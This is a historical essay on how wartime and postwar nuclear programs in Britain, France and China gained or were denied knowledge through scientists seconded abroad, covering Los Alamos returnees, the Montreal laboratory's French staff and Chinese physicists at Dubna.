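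For most of its duration, the British program had one of the nineteen returning specialists in charge and a few more on call, so it did not test what all nineteen could do together. The team that Penney briefed in 1948 consisted of mathematicians, chemists and other scientists, apparently with few conventional engineers. A contemporary verdict in *First Waltz* calls the resulting design "sound enough in principle, but unpolished in the engineering sense". Correcting this took a long and expensive series of improvements.

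### What they knew and what they had to find out

MacKenzie and Spinardi found that the returnees could list the bomb's components very clearly and explain how it worked. Their practical knowledge was patchier. They remembered some tricks for handling plutonium, but they had only a sketchy grasp of its metallurgy, and none of them knew how to make the crucibles for melting it. They also had to work out for themselves how to produce and handle another radioactive material the bomb needed.

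These gaps match the areas where Los Alamos had not put British staff. The match is better evidence of what secondees fail to learn when a host keeps them away from a subject than of how much they learn when it lets them work on it. The Americans had asked for Peierls and his colleagues because they already knew about blast waves, so the British would have been strong in that subject without going to New Mexico, whereas plutonium was new to them before the war and mostly still new afterwards.

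Returnees who knew from Los Alamos what the finished bomb should be like did not necessarily know how to manufacture it. British scientists had played central parts in the work on the explosive components there, and the home team felt confident about them, but the components still gave a lot of trouble in production. The team had to invent ways of making the firing circuits, and the women who assembled them had to practise until they could do it reliably.

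Britain filled much of the gap in its knowledge of plutonium through staff it had placed in a different joint project, in Canada, first at Montreal and later at Chalk River. At the end of 1946 the British authorities asked their chemists there, under Robert Spence, to devise an industrial process for separating plutonium by September 1947. Spence had twelve chemists and chemical engineers, five assistants and four irradiated rods from an American reactor. The team extracted 20 milligrams of plutonium from the rods, about enough to cover a pinhead, and devised the process by the deadline.

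Christopher Hinton, the engineer who had to build the factories, had known nothing about atomic energy when he took the job. He was basing a very large plant on test-tube work, and he thought nobody would be able to enter it for repairs. The pilot plant at Chalk River, meant to confirm the process, was a year late. By the summer of 1949 the research information was six to twelve months behind his schedule, and he doubted that he could deliver on time. News that the first run with real material had worked arrived on the morning of the meeting called to deal with the crisis.

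Transferring the knowledge within Britain was hard too. Scientists at Harwell made Britain's first plutonium metal in December 1951, from Canadian material, and purified it very well. When industrial workers at the Windscale factory took over the finishing process, an intermediate product that had been pink at Harwell came out greenish-brown. Windscale's first metal, on 31 March 1952, was too impure for a bomb, although Penney did get what he needed in time. Given these problems in a handover between two British sites in the same program, scientists who had worked in other departments at Los Alamos could hardly have prepared a factory for this process from memory.

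### Why it took five years

The first plan for a postwar atomic research establishment, drawn up in November 1944, allowed for fewer than 400 staff to cover both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952 the program had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. The plan covered one establishment and the later total covers the whole program, so the figures are not quite comparable, but the weapons staff alone were more than double the original allowance. Peierls and James Chadwick had helped to draw up the plan. Oppenheimer had made a similar underestimate before Los Alamos opened, but Peierls had already seen the laboratory from inside when he worked on this plan.

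Penney began assembling his team in June 1947, and Britain tested its bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952. The British had set out to copy the American bomb, yet they took a little over five years, compared with about three for the original. One possible reason is missing tacit knowledge, to which MacKenzie and Spinardi give considerable weight. But the team also had to repeat experiments because the detailed numerical results had stayed at Los Alamos. American reports would have supplied those numbers without any visiting scientists, so this part of the delay shows the value of documents.

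Britain was also short of money and materials, and other government organisations with different priorities were slow to release skilled staff. Producing the plutonium could alone account for most of the five years. Hinton set up his headquarters early in 1946, but his factory didn't produce any plutonium metal until the spring of 1952. Even if Penney had remembered every detail of Los Alamos, he couldn't have tested a complete bomb much sooner than he did.

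Yet while it waited for plutonium, the bomb team spent a frantic final year solving serious problems at the last moment. It was not sure until trials in the summer of 1952 that small imperfections in the explosive components would not matter. If the plutonium had arrived earlier, the rest of the weapon might not have been ready. But officials had fixed the test date in 1950, and a team that knows its material will not arrive before a certain month has little reason to finish long before then.

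Some of the delay came from the team's own choices. The British did not want a bomber to take off carrying a fully assembled weapon, so in September 1950 Penney reluctantly altered the design to let the crew complete it in flight. The team changed the design again in 1951, which made manufacturing more demanding. According to *First Waltz*, the finished bomb was better than American weapons of late 1946 in several respects, including safer loading, quicker assembly and easier storage. The comparison is generous, because the Americans had better weapons by 1952. Still, the team spent some of the five years improving the American bomb, which would have been unwise if they had only half understood it.

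Plutonium production probably set the earliest possible date for the British bomb, while missing practical knowledge did more to increase the number of people and the amount of work needed. The records don't show more precisely how much each contributed to the delay.

### What the returnees saved

Any estimate of how much time Penney and his colleagues saved the British program depends on comparisons with other countries, none of them very close. The most useful is with France, whose program also took about five years, from 1955 to 1960, although it had no one with experience of weapons design at Los Alamos. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that the British returnees saved no time.

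The French may have needed more people. In 1957 their weapons work employed more than 750, not counting those who produced plutonium, and the number tripled within two years. That larger number would be roughly twice the British weapons staff of early 1952, though the two countries may not have counted in the same way. France also started eight years later, when more had been published and the British had shown that a country other than a superpower could succeed. These differences affect the comparison in opposite directions. Los Alamos experience may have saved Britain staff rather than years, but showing this would require much better figures.

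The British avoided some wrong turns taken at Los Alamos. The laboratory spent more than a year planning a type of plutonium bomb that it had to abandon in July 1944, when it found that plutonium from reactors would not work in it. Penney's team began with the type that had worked. This saved time, but it did not depend on having experienced staff, because Fuchs's description gave the Soviet team the same head start.

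The choice of material is a better example of what people brought home. Scientists who had stayed in Britain strongly favoured enriched uranium, which they had studied. Those who had been in the United States argued for plutonium because it was the more efficient explosive, even though they knew little about producing it. The government eventually chose plutonium because it was cheaper, so the returnees may only have pushed it towards a choice it would have made anyway.

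Penney's quick start probably owed more to his experience. He could divide an unfamiliar job into tasks for separate teams because he had been in the small group at Los Alamos that made the main decisions about the project. A newcomer working from the same description would have had more trouble judging which tasks would be hard.

Fakley says taking part indisputably benefited the British considerably, but gives no estimate in years or pounds. Penney, who had an obvious interest in the matter, edited the text. Fakley's claim is believable for the bomb's general design and the management of the project, but much weaker for manufacturing, where the British had to learn most things again.

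### The 1958 agreement

The American ban on sharing information lasted, with small exceptions, for more than a decade. Under a limited arrangement in 1948, Britain received some technical information in return for more uranium for the American program and an end to the wartime commitments. American officials disagreed about how far to take the arrangement, and the Pentagon doubted that Britain was a safe place for atomic plants. After the first Soviet test in 1949, the British asked for full collaboration, including on weapons, and in November they asked to use an American test site. Washington was slow to answer about the site, so Britain turned to Australia.

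Any small chance of a joint program ended in February 1950, when Britain exposed Fuchs as a spy. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer" and did not come out in his time. Fuchs had been on loan from Britain, which lost access for years because of his spying. A host that admits foreign staff has to trust the lending government's vetting as well as its intentions, and after Fuchs the Americans no longer trusted Britain's vetting.

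Britain's successful test in 1952 did not change this by itself. Congress revised the law in 1954, and the two countries reached a military agreement the following year, but the agreement covered subjects such as defence planning and training. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1956) that American law still barred disclosing information about how to design and make atomic weapons.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which left the American defence establishment feeling vulnerable. That month the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest that they pool their efforts. In November Britain tested a hydrogen bomb. Brown's account puts more weight on Sputnik and Macmillan's diplomacy than on the test. That seems right for the timing, since Britain had been a nuclear power for five years without getting what it wanted.

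Britain's own progress made the bargain easier for Washington to accept. By 1958, sharing weapons designs would only improve an ally's existing nuclear arsenal, whereas in 1946 it would have helped to create a second nuclear power. The preamble to the UK Government's *Agreement Between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1958), signed with the United States on 3 July, states that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". According to Fakley, when their scientists compared their work, they found that they had developed remarkably similar technology over the previous eleven years. The Americans therefore had less of a lead to lose and some chance of learning from the British.

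The partners were still far from equal. *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* (London Review of Books) argues that Britain's standing rested partly on bluff about its hydrogen bombs, and British engineers later adapted American hydrogen weapons for their own use. A further agreement in May 1959 allowed Britain to buy parts of atomic weapons, though not complete warheads, and let nuclear materials pass in both directions, the prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1959).

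## French scientists at the Montreal Laboratory and American limits on foreign staff

For most of the first eight months of 1943, before British scientists went to Los Alamos, the United States withheld information from Britain. The dispute nearly paralysed a British-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, where several of the leading staff were French. France had signed none of the agreements between the partners, yet four of these French scientists later helped build its atomic energy commission. Their case gives some idea of why a leading state turns away foreign staff and how much this protects.

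### The American objections

By late 1942 the American project was moving from laboratory research to building factories. Vannevar Bush, who directed wartime research for the US government, and his colleague James Conant, the president of Harvard, had to decide how much of this next stage to share with Britain. According to Delime (2022), in *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, Conant set out three options in a memorandum of 14 December: end all exchange, continue it in every field and even exchange staff, or restrict it field by field. He preferred the third. On plutonium and heavy water, he would share research but nothing about industrial production, and he would not let scientists from the British-Canadian group enter American plants.

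Conant thought the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to win the war. Britain was not producing plutonium or enriched uranium, so learning how would not help it fight. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, quotes Conant's main argument for keeping information at home: "Secrecy could be more easily controlled." Conant also saw that sharing research while holding back engineering would be hard, because "the same people are often involved in both". Wellerstein points out that Klaus Fuchs later proved Conant right about secrecy, but that the visitors had more to offer than Conant thought, as the British work at Los Alamos showed.

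Bush suspected that Britain wanted American knowledge for a postwar nuclear industry, although the memorandum did not discuss trade. Wallace Akers, who ran the British project, came from Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), the country's largest chemical company. In July 1943 Winston Churchill assured Bush that he cared only about the war. By Bush's own account, he asked why an ICI engineer was then representing Britain, and Churchill looked to his advisers for a denial, but none of them gave one. Turchetti (2020), in *The (Science Diplomacy) Origins of the Cold War*, notes that American companies such as DuPont also hoped to profit from the research and welcomed Akers's removal.

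President Roosevelt approved the restrictions on 28 December 1942. Delime thinks Roosevelt lost his last doubts about them when he learned that Britain had agreed in September to exchange information about weapons with the Soviet Union. He now had to consider what Britain might pass to Moscow, as well as how Britain might use the knowledge.

A year earlier the two countries had been in opposite positions. Villa recounts in *Alliance Politics and Atomic Collaboration, 1941-1943* that in the autumn of 1941, when Britain seemed to be ahead, the United States proposed a joint project and offered to pay for it. Britain put the Americans off, mainly because it did not want to share such a powerful weapon. By August 1942, when Britain asked to collaborate, the Americans had decided to go ahead alone. Each government was keen to pool its work when it was behind and reluctant when it was ahead, as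 the idea of relative gains predicts. Villa also finds resentment at the earlier rebuff and a quarrel over when to invade France.

Bush was at least partly right about British motives. John Anderson, the minister responsible for the project, wrote, "We cannot afford after the war to face the future without this weapon". But this ambition was military, and Churchill proved willing to give up the commercial ambition.

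### The Quebec Agreement

Churchill and Roosevelt settled the dispute in the *Quebec Agreement*, signed on 19 August 1943. It promised "full and effective interchange" in research and development, but only between people in the two countries working on the same parts of the subject. A committee of American, British and Canadian members would approve separate arrangements in each field for sharing information on the design, construction and operation of large plants. Neither government could tell a third party anything about the work without the other's consent. The President would set the terms on which Britain could share in any postwar industrial or commercial benefits.

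These rules compartmentalised the project by country. A British scientist could expect to learn about a subject only if Britain was already working on it, which limited how far secondees could fill gaps in their home programme. The committee also had to approve most postings. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Robert Norris explains that General Groves used the clause on separate arrangements to withhold engineering know-how.

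The agreement set no rules for what scientists could do with their knowledge after going home, and it did not mention the French staff already working for Britain. It restricted British commerce after the war but placed no obligation on France.

The distinction between research and industrial production mattered again in 1946, when Britain wanted American help with its plutonium plants. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, President Truman replied that he had agreed to share basic science, not plant designs or help with construction.

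### A laboratory short of data

The French scientists' work began in the Paris laboratory of Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team was among the first to study chain reactions in uranium. When France fell in June 1940, Joliot-Curie stayed behind, but his assistants Hans Halban, an Austrian physicist, and the Russian-born Lew Kowarski escaped to Britain. They brought knowledge that Britain lacked and almost all the world's heavy water, which makes a chain reaction possible in natural uranium because it slows neutrons without absorbing many of them.

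They continued their work at Cambridge until late 1942, when most of the group moved to Montreal to be closer to American scientists and supplies. Villa adds that British officials thought the team had finished its most useful work on the bomb and would use up scarce resources in Britain. Halban became director of the Montreal laboratory, while Kowarski, who had fallen out with him, stayed in Cambridge until 1944. The physicist Pierre Auger and the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt also joined. Guéron was on loan from the Free French, Charles de Gaulle's movement, and from July 1944 he and Goldschmidt were formally seconded from the French scientific mission in Britain.

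Conant's letter ending the existing exchange reached the Canadians on 2 January 1943, before some of the staff had arrived. The laboratory had moved across the Atlantic partly to work with Fermi's group at Chicago, which was no longer possible. It also struggled to get uranium and heavy water because the Americans had already ordered much of the Canadian supply.

The British then made matters worse by keeping Halban from the Americans. In February Enrico Fermi, whose group had built the first nuclear reactor two months earlier, asked to question him about an experiment that Halban and Kowarski had done at Cambridge in 1940. Anderson refused to let Halban go, so Fermi and Harold Urey, the discoverer of heavy hydrogen, had to judge the experiment from the reports. These gave a multiplication factor of 1.18, plus or minus 0.07, where theory predicted about 1.02. The factor is the average number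 of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before, and a chain reaction needs at least 1 to keep going. The reports gave the results of a complicated calculation but almost none of the raw data, so Fermi and Urey decided that somebody would have to repeat the experiment. Halban could have explained what he had done, though Fermi already thought poorly of his work and might not have believed him.

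Exchange resumed slowly after the Quebec Agreement. At a meeting in Chicago on 8 January 1944, Groves and James Chadwick, the senior British scientist, announced that the collaboration would exclude plutonium chemistry. The organisers had not invited Guéron because he answered to the Free French. The joint committee approved a Canadian heavy-water reactor on 13 April 1944, about a year and a half after the first staff reached Montreal.

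In return, the Americans wanted staff changes. Delime cites the historian Septimus Paul, who found that they objected to Halban's French nationality and his links with ICI, and insisted on an English or Canadian director. The British physicist John Cockcroft replaced him that month. The negotiations with Groves also called for fewer non-British staff and for long contracts for any foreigners the laboratory could not do without. Long contracts delay secondees from taking knowledge home, but also give them more time to acquire it.

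The Americans were responsible for only part of the lost time. Halban's colleagues found him exasperating, and Jack Mackenzie, who oversaw the laboratory for Canada, blamed him for keeping Canadian staff in the dark. Mackenzie also had some sympathy with American fears about a mixed group "whose loyalties could not be guaranteed for any length of time". Chadwick put most of the available British scientists into the American project because he thought Britain would learn more there than from a separate effort.

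### What the French learned anyway

Goldschmidt had already learned some of what the Americans wanted to withhold. In the summer of 1942, before the restrictions, he worked in Chicago with Glenn Seaborg, one of the discoverers of plutonium. He came to Canada knowing how to separate plutonium from irradiated uranium, and brought a few micrograms of it with him. Theatrum Belli's *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys (1939-1945)*, a summary of Delime's thesis, reports that the Free French scientific mission had arranged his stay in Chicago.

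In 1944 the Americans gave Montreal some irradiated uranium but not their methods for extracting the plutonium. Goldschmidt dissolved three rods and, using the technique he had practised in Chicago, isolated six milligrams over several weeks. His team, which grew from four people to ten, then tested about two hundred solvents to find one that would draw plutonium out of the solution. They found a process good enough for a pilot plant but not for a factory, and the Canadians later replaced it with an American one. Because of the restrictions, the laboratory spent months on a poorer method, but the work gave Goldschmidt the kind of experience that France would need.

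The Americans were more open about heavy-water reactors. Cockcroft had brought Kowarski to Canada to build a small one. In 1944 Kowarski visited the first heavy-water reactor, near Chicago, and spent two days with its designer, Walter Zinn. He adopted some of Zinn's ideas and returned in April 1945 to study the control systems. His own reactor, ZEEP, started up at Chalk River on 5 September 1945, eleven months after he formally proposed it, and was the first reactor to operate outside the United States.

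Kowarski had now taken a reactor from proposal to operation, which he could not have done in Paris before the war. Guéron later admitted that the scientists had boasted about managing without engineers and had underestimated the problems of construction. They learned about those problems at Chalk River, in a project that France did not fund.

### Patents and the road to Paris

The French scientists also had a legal claim to the technology. In 1939 Joliot-Curie's team applied for patents on a basic nuclear reactor and assigned the rights to the French national research agency. Wellerstein's *Vannevar Bush worries about French Patents* describes how Bush arranged for the US patent office to keep the American applications secret. Britain had signed contracts about the patents with Halban and Kowarski in September 1942 but still needed French approval. The British had not told the Americans about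 their commitments to the French.

An American court finally rejected the applications in 1959 because it found the description "insufficient to teach those skilled in the art" how to build a reactor. Wellerstein thinks it was a little unfair to judge a 1939 text by what engineers knew twenty years later. Still, the ruling shows how far the patents were from a working design, and why Kowarski's experience was more useful to France than the documents.

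Guéron, Goldschmidt and Auger decided in the summer of 1944 to break their oath of secrecy. On 11 July, when de Gaulle visited Ottawa, Guéron got three minutes alone with him. Guéron told him that the Americans expected to have a uranium weapon within a year and that France should restart its own research as soon as possible. Goldschmidt later wrote that the Americans' habit of treating the French as potential traitors had helped push the three men to break the oath. Goldschmidt had reason to offer an excuse, and Guéron explained the decision differently, saying that de Gaulle needed a more realistic view of American power.

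After the liberation of Paris, the French scientists wanted to make the home visits their contracts allowed. Groves distrusted Joliot-Curie, who was a communist and who Groves believed had collaborated with the Germans. He approved a trip by Guéron in October but had an agent follow him. Guéron met Joliot-Curie and, by his own account, did not mention the work. He also spent time in the government building where his brother had an office, and afterwards asked Chadwick how anyone could know that he hadn't told the whole cabinet.

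Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, wanted to stop further visits. Akers argued that secrecy would fail anyway, because any country with reasonable scientific and industrial resources could follow up the published discovery of fission. Anderson agreed, and warned that treating the French as prisoners would provoke their government into demanding a share of the project. Delime suspects that both men cared more about keeping Guéron and Goldschmidt at work in Canada than about fairness to France.

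Anderson therefore let Halban go to Paris, where he arrived on 24 November. Halban was to persuade Joliot-Curie to leave the patent question alone for the time being. In exchange, he could tell him that chain reactions worked with heavy water and with graphite, and that it seemed better to keep the uranium in separate pieces than to mix it with the heavy water. He could also say that reactors produced a new element, plutonium, which chemists could separate and which would undergo fission. He was not to mention the bomb work at Los Alamos.

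Anderson told the American ambassador, John Winant, that Halban had disclosed "the barest outline". Delime disagrees, with good reason, because each point could save a new program from trying something that would not work. But Halban probably delivered the information only a year or so early, because his colleagues were due to return with much more. Joliot-Curie had already decided to use heavy water after Auger told him that the Canadians were using it.

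### Groves and the remaining staff

Winant had agreed to Halban's visit without waiting for an answer from Washington, and Groves had not seen the list of topics. When Halban reached New York in late December, American agents recorded his conversations. Chadwick, who had tried to delay the trip, summoned Goldschmidt the next day to report what Halban had told him. Isegoria's *France acquired a bargaining power out of all proportion* (2025) quotes Groves's memoirs, in which he complained that France had gained far more leverage than its patents justified.

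Halban resigned from the laboratory on 1 April 1945 and could not enter it again without Cockcroft's permission. He stayed in North America as a consultant but found no university laboratory that would take him. The British and Americans suspected him of giving away their secrets, and Joliot-Curie was angry with him too. Halban's son says in Manhattan Project Voices' *Philippe Halban's Interview* that Joliot-Curie thought Halban had told the British and Americans too much.

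The Americans now wanted the remaining French scientists to leave as well. Yet in April 1945 Cockcroft, following the joint committee's instructions, asked to keep Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt until June 1946. The French mission offered to let them stay until January. The hosts faced a risk either way, because the scientists would learn more if they stayed, and France could use what they already knew if they left.

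The Americans had been right to expect that the French would tell their own government something. But Alan Nunn May, the scientist at the laboratory who spied for the Soviet Union, was British. He had been Kowarski's acting chief at Chalk River. The French had no part in his spying, but his exposure hastened their departure.

### The French reactor and plutonium

De Gaulle's government created the French atomic energy commission in October 1945, with Joliot-Curie as its scientific head. Auger became one of its first commissioners. Kowarski directed reactor construction from 1946, and Guéron and Goldschmidt ran much of the chemistry.

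France's first reactor, ZOE, started up on 15 December 1948, about a year after Britain's first. Like ZEEP, it used heavy water and produced almost no power. In late 1949 Goldschmidt's chemists separated the first milligrams of French plutonium from ZOE's fuel. Joliot-Curie had guessed in his talks with Halban that France would need five years to catch up with Britain. France had not caught up on an industrial scale by then, but within four years it had rebuilt a ruined laboratory system enough to produce a working reactor.

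The exiles deserve only part of the credit for this, although Theatrum Belli gives them almost all of it. Joliot-Curie had led the original research, and he and other scientists who had stayed in France also built the new commission. The exiles added recent practical experience. Kowarski had built nearly the same kind of reactor before, and Goldschmidt was one of very few people outside the United States who had handled plutonium. Even so, ZOE began operating more than two years after the first scientists returned, whereas ZEEP had taken eleven months from formal proposal to operation. France had to prepare its own uranium and find about five tonnes of heavy water, of which Canada and Britain returned only twelve litres. As in Britain, a lack of materials and industry probably held the program back more than a lack of ideas.

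The American restrictions therefore did not stop the transfer of reactor technology, and there is little sign that they delayed it much. They worked better for subjects that the French never saw. None of the four had worked at Los Alamos or in the plutonium plants at Hanford. The French bomb came late, but this is weak evidence that the lack of such experience mattered, because France did not start on the bomb in earnest until 1955.

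The American limits on foreign staff mostly harmed the country's partners, most clearly at the joint laboratory, which spent more than a year without a definite task. Chadwick told Kowarski that the project had lost two years between the autumns of 1941 and 1943, though he attributed part of that loss to British hesitation. The United States could exclude foreign staff with little harm to its own bomb project because the plutonium came from graphite reactors that did not depend on Montreal. Conant had predicted that losing Halban's group would not greatly hamper the American effort.

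## Chinese physicists at the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research in Dubna

The Soviet Union separated open research from weapons work by laboratory, whereas Conant had tried to separate them by field within a single partnership. In 1956 it opened a formerly secret accelerator site at Dubna, north of Moscow, to physicists from other communist countries, and kept bomb design elsewhere. China, which had secretly decided in 1955 to build a bomb, sent some of its best physicists to Dubna, and some of them later worked on nuclear weapons. Their case helps show what a weapons program can gain from staff who spent years abroad on work with no military use.

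### An open institute on a secret site

The Dubna laboratory began in 1946 as part of the Soviet atomic project. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov's *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*, Soviet scientists heard about CERN, the new European laboratory for particle physics, at a conference in Geneva in 1955 and proposed a socialist equivalent. Dubna already had one large accelerator, and a second, nearly ready, would give protons more energy than any other machine of the time. The Soviet government agreed to declassify both.

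Eleven countries signed the agreement to create the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) on 26 March 1956. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives, puts the Soviet share of the costs at 50 percent and China's at 20. Da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov put the Soviet share at 47 percent and the smaller members' shares at between 1 and 7 percent each. China therefore paid far more than any other member except the Soviet Union. JINR's rules promised every member the scientific results.

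The number of Chinese staff is uncertain. *JINR issues results* (2025), in the institute's weekly newspaper *Dubna. Science. Commonwealth. Progress*, counts 104 foreign specialists at Dubna by the end of 1957. They came from all the member countries, so the Chinese group must have been much smaller.

### Wang Ganchang and a new particle

The best known of the Chinese secondees, Wang Ganchang, was in his late forties when he arrived in 1956 and needed little basic training. JINR's *Remembering Founders* (2022) records that he had studied in Berlin, headed a university physics department for fourteen years and run a mountain station for studying cosmic rays. Zuoyue Wang's *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (2010) adds that Wang Ganchang's doctoral supervisor was Lise Meitner, who later helped explain nuclear fission. He had also done some military work in 1952, when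 the Chinese authorities sent him to the Korean front to find out whether the Americans were firing small atomic shells. He tested the fragments with a simple Geiger counter and found no extra radioactivity.

At Dubna he led the group that worked with a bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid in which fast charged particles leave trails of bubbles that a camera records. Early in 1960 Anatoly Kuznetsov, a young Soviet member of the group, was looking through photographs that colleagues had already checked. The weekly's *Under the sign of antisigma-minus-hyperon* (2026) describes how he noticed a kinked track and, separately, a burst of other tracks that seemed to start at the kink. An antineutron annihilating in a carbon nucleus could have caused the burst, but an ordinary neutron could not. If so, the kinked track belonged to an antisigma-minus hyperon, the antimatter partner of a short-lived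 relative of the proton, which nobody had seen before.

The whole group, including Wang, spent about six weeks checking the measurements, and Kuznetsov took the manuscript to Moscow on 24 March. The particle had appeared in only one of some 40,000 photographs. A veteran of the laboratory said he would probably have noticed something else in such a crowded picture.

The group had members from six countries, several of whom had recently been students. Kuznetsov credited Wang and Vladimir Veksler, the head of the laboratory, with teaching them to work as scientists. The Soviet hosts therefore gained a teacher and an experienced group leader in Wang. His pupils included at least two younger Chinese physicists, who probably learned more at Dubna than he did.

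The members elected Wang vice-director of the institute. The institute's biographies of him usually date this to 1958, but JINR (2026) reports that his family has since received a copy of the minutes of his election in 1959. Sources also disagree about when he left. Shen and Xia, following a Chinese institutional history, say February 1960, while the institute says he went home on 22 December that year and joined the bomb project. The later date is more likely, because the newspaper reports that he was working on the new particle in February and March.

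### What Dubna could teach

Wang spoke warmly of his hosts. "Whatever we didn't know, they would tell us," he said, according to Shen and Xia. Zhou Guangzhao, a theoretical physicist who also later worked on nuclear weapons and headed the Chinese Academy of Sciences, praised the frequent, unrestrained debates and how quickly the laboratory took up results from elsewhere. His comments appeared in April 1957 in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, which at the time was unlikely to print complaints about Soviet hosts. But particle physicists could be open with one another because they had no secrets to keep.

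Liu, Wang and Zhemchugov (2021), in *Chinese Scientists in Dubna (1956-1965)*, name two major results from the Chinese staff's time there. The results, neither of which is useful for designing a bomb, were the new particle and a proof of the partial conservation of axial current, a rule in the theory of the weak nuclear force.

The physicists' working methods might have been more useful. Experimenters at Dubna learned how to build detectors and organise a large group to search for a rare event. The staff also had very slow computers. In 1960 the institute's only working machine performed about 100 operations a second, and for one conference the physicists could process only 200 of their 2,000 photographs. Chinese bomb theorists soon faced long calculations too, and someone who had worked under these conditions might have been good at planning them, though this is a guess.

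Much of what a bomb project needs was missing from Dubna. A particle physicist there would not have learned how to shape explosives to compress a metal core evenly, how to enrich uranium, or how to manufacture weapon parts. China depended on a separate arrangement with the Soviet Union for help with these.

### What Soviet advisers withheld

At first the Soviet Union offered China help only with peaceful nuclear energy. It supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron for a site outside Beijing, and sent specialists to train the staff. But in October 1957 it promised to help China build a complete atomic industry and to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints. Shen and Xia argue that Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made this promise in return for Mao Zedong's support against rivals in Moscow.

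Each Soviet specialist who came to lecture on the bomb in 1958 had strict instructions to discuss only the part of the 1951 Soviet bomb for which he had been responsible. Soviet leaders had rejected a proposal to share a more advanced design. One lecturer covered the general physics, another the explosive charge, and another the casing and automatic equipment. A Chinese listener could combine the lectures, but a question that fell between two specialties might go unanswered.

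Fear of punishment made some advisers say less than the rules allowed. A 1957 report to the Soviet leadership found that several advisers who went to China as teachers had not been briefed on what was secret. So they kept quiet or repeated what the Chinese had already read in newspapers. General Aleksandr Savel'ev, who went in 1959 to train missile crews, asked for guidance, and his commander told him not to answer Chinese questions in case he gave away state secrets by accident.

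The Soviet lecturers believed they had given the Chinese everything they wanted, within the limits of what Moscow allowed and what the lecturers themselves knew. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's weapons research, thought the Soviet Union offered outdated equipment because it wanted to "keep a substantial distance ahead of us". Both accounts can be true, because a lecturer could answer every permitted question about a 1951 bomb and still leave China years behind. Nie's complaint describes a state limiting its help, even to an ally, to protect its relative position.

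The teaching model never arrived. Soviet officials asked China to build a secure storeroom for it, and approved the storeroom only after the Chinese had improved it. According to a Russian account, the model and its documents meanwhile waited under guard in sealed railway carriages for an order to leave. In June 1959 Moscow suspended the delivery, saying that news of the gift could wreck nuclear test ban talks with the United States and Britain, and that China would need at least two more years to make its bomb material anyway.

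Shen and Xia think the main cause was China's shelling of Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, in the summer of 1958. Mao had not consulted Khrushchev, who feared that China might drag the Soviet Union into a war. A quarrel over an unexploded American missile that had landed in China made things worse. The Chinese were slow to hand it over for study, and when they did, a key part of its guidance system was missing, which showed Soviet leaders that China could also withhold technology.

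Soviet officials then tightened the rules for their own scientists. According to a December 1959 report to the KGB, the Soviet security service, the Chinese at an institute in Beijing had asked a visiting Soviet academician about classified subjects but had not let him find out basic facts about their own laboratories. In March 1960 the party leadership approved a resolution on protecting state secrets in academic exchanges, which barred Soviet specialists working abroad from showing foreigners secret material beyond what existing agreements allowed. By 23 August the Soviet Union had withdrawn all its specialists from China's nuclear industry.

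Chinese physicists could still work at Dubna, and Wang stayed for another four months, according to the institute's dates. The Soviet Union was apparently much more worried about its specialists in China than about Chinese particle physicists on its own soil.

### What China still had to do

When the specialists left, China had finished only nine of the thirty nuclear projects the Soviet Union had agreed to support. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou was nearly complete, but the Soviets had not supplied the uranium compound it was meant to process. JPRS's *Selections From 'China Today'* (1988), an American government translation of China's official nuclear history, describes how Chinese institutes built small, simple facilities to make the compound themselves. The Lanzhou plant produced its first uranium suitable for a bomb on 14 January 1964.

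Serious work on the design also began in 1960. The weapons institute had no test site for explosives, so it borrowed an army firing range outside Beijing. Its theorists spent more than a year repeating calculations before they understood how the core would compress. For neutron experiments, the institute used instruments and staff from the Institute of Atomic Energy, which the Soviet Union had helped to equip. By the end of 1962 the researchers had a fairly systematic understanding of the enriched-uranium design.

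The official history stresses self-reliance throughout, so it may understate what the Chinese remembered from the Soviet lectures. Shen and Xia argue that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the earlier Soviet agreements. Both accounts can be largely right, since the Soviet Union supplied much of the industrial base, while the Chinese had to work out many of the processes and finish the design.

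After Moscow suspended delivery of the model bomb, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told officials to plan for eight years of work on the bomb. China exploded its first on 16 October 1964, little more than five years later. Either Zhou was being cautious or the Soviet withdrawal did less damage than he feared.

### How much the Dubna years mattered

Shen and Xia conclude that Dubna largely laid the "theoretical and personnel foundation" for the Chinese weapons program. Liu and colleagues say that the experience turned Chinese scientists into a new force in the nuclear industry. Neither account estimates how much time this saved. It is easy to show that Dubna's former staff mattered to the program, but much harder to show that their time at Dubna was the reason.

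The claim is weak for the senior physicists. Wang Ganchang had led research for two decades before he went to Dubna. Qian Sanqiang, who directed China's main nuclear physics institute, had trained in Paris in the laboratories of Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. Zuoyue Wang describes how the first generation of modern Chinese scientists trained abroad, especially in the United States, and returned to found the country's research institutions. By the time China wanted a bomb, it already had people who could lead a laboratory and train others.

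Dubna was also a small part of the Soviet contribution. The Soviet adviser Evgeny Vorobyev worked at Qian's institute from May 1957 to November 1959. Shen and Xia report that the number of nuclear physicists at the institute grew from about 60 to 6,000 while he was there. The 6,000 surely includes technicians and other staff, but even 600 physicists would be several times the whole foreign contingent at Dubna in 1957. Another 260 or so Chinese trained in nuclear engineering and design, some in China and some in the Soviet Union. Soviet instructors were also teaching workers in other Chinese industries at the time.

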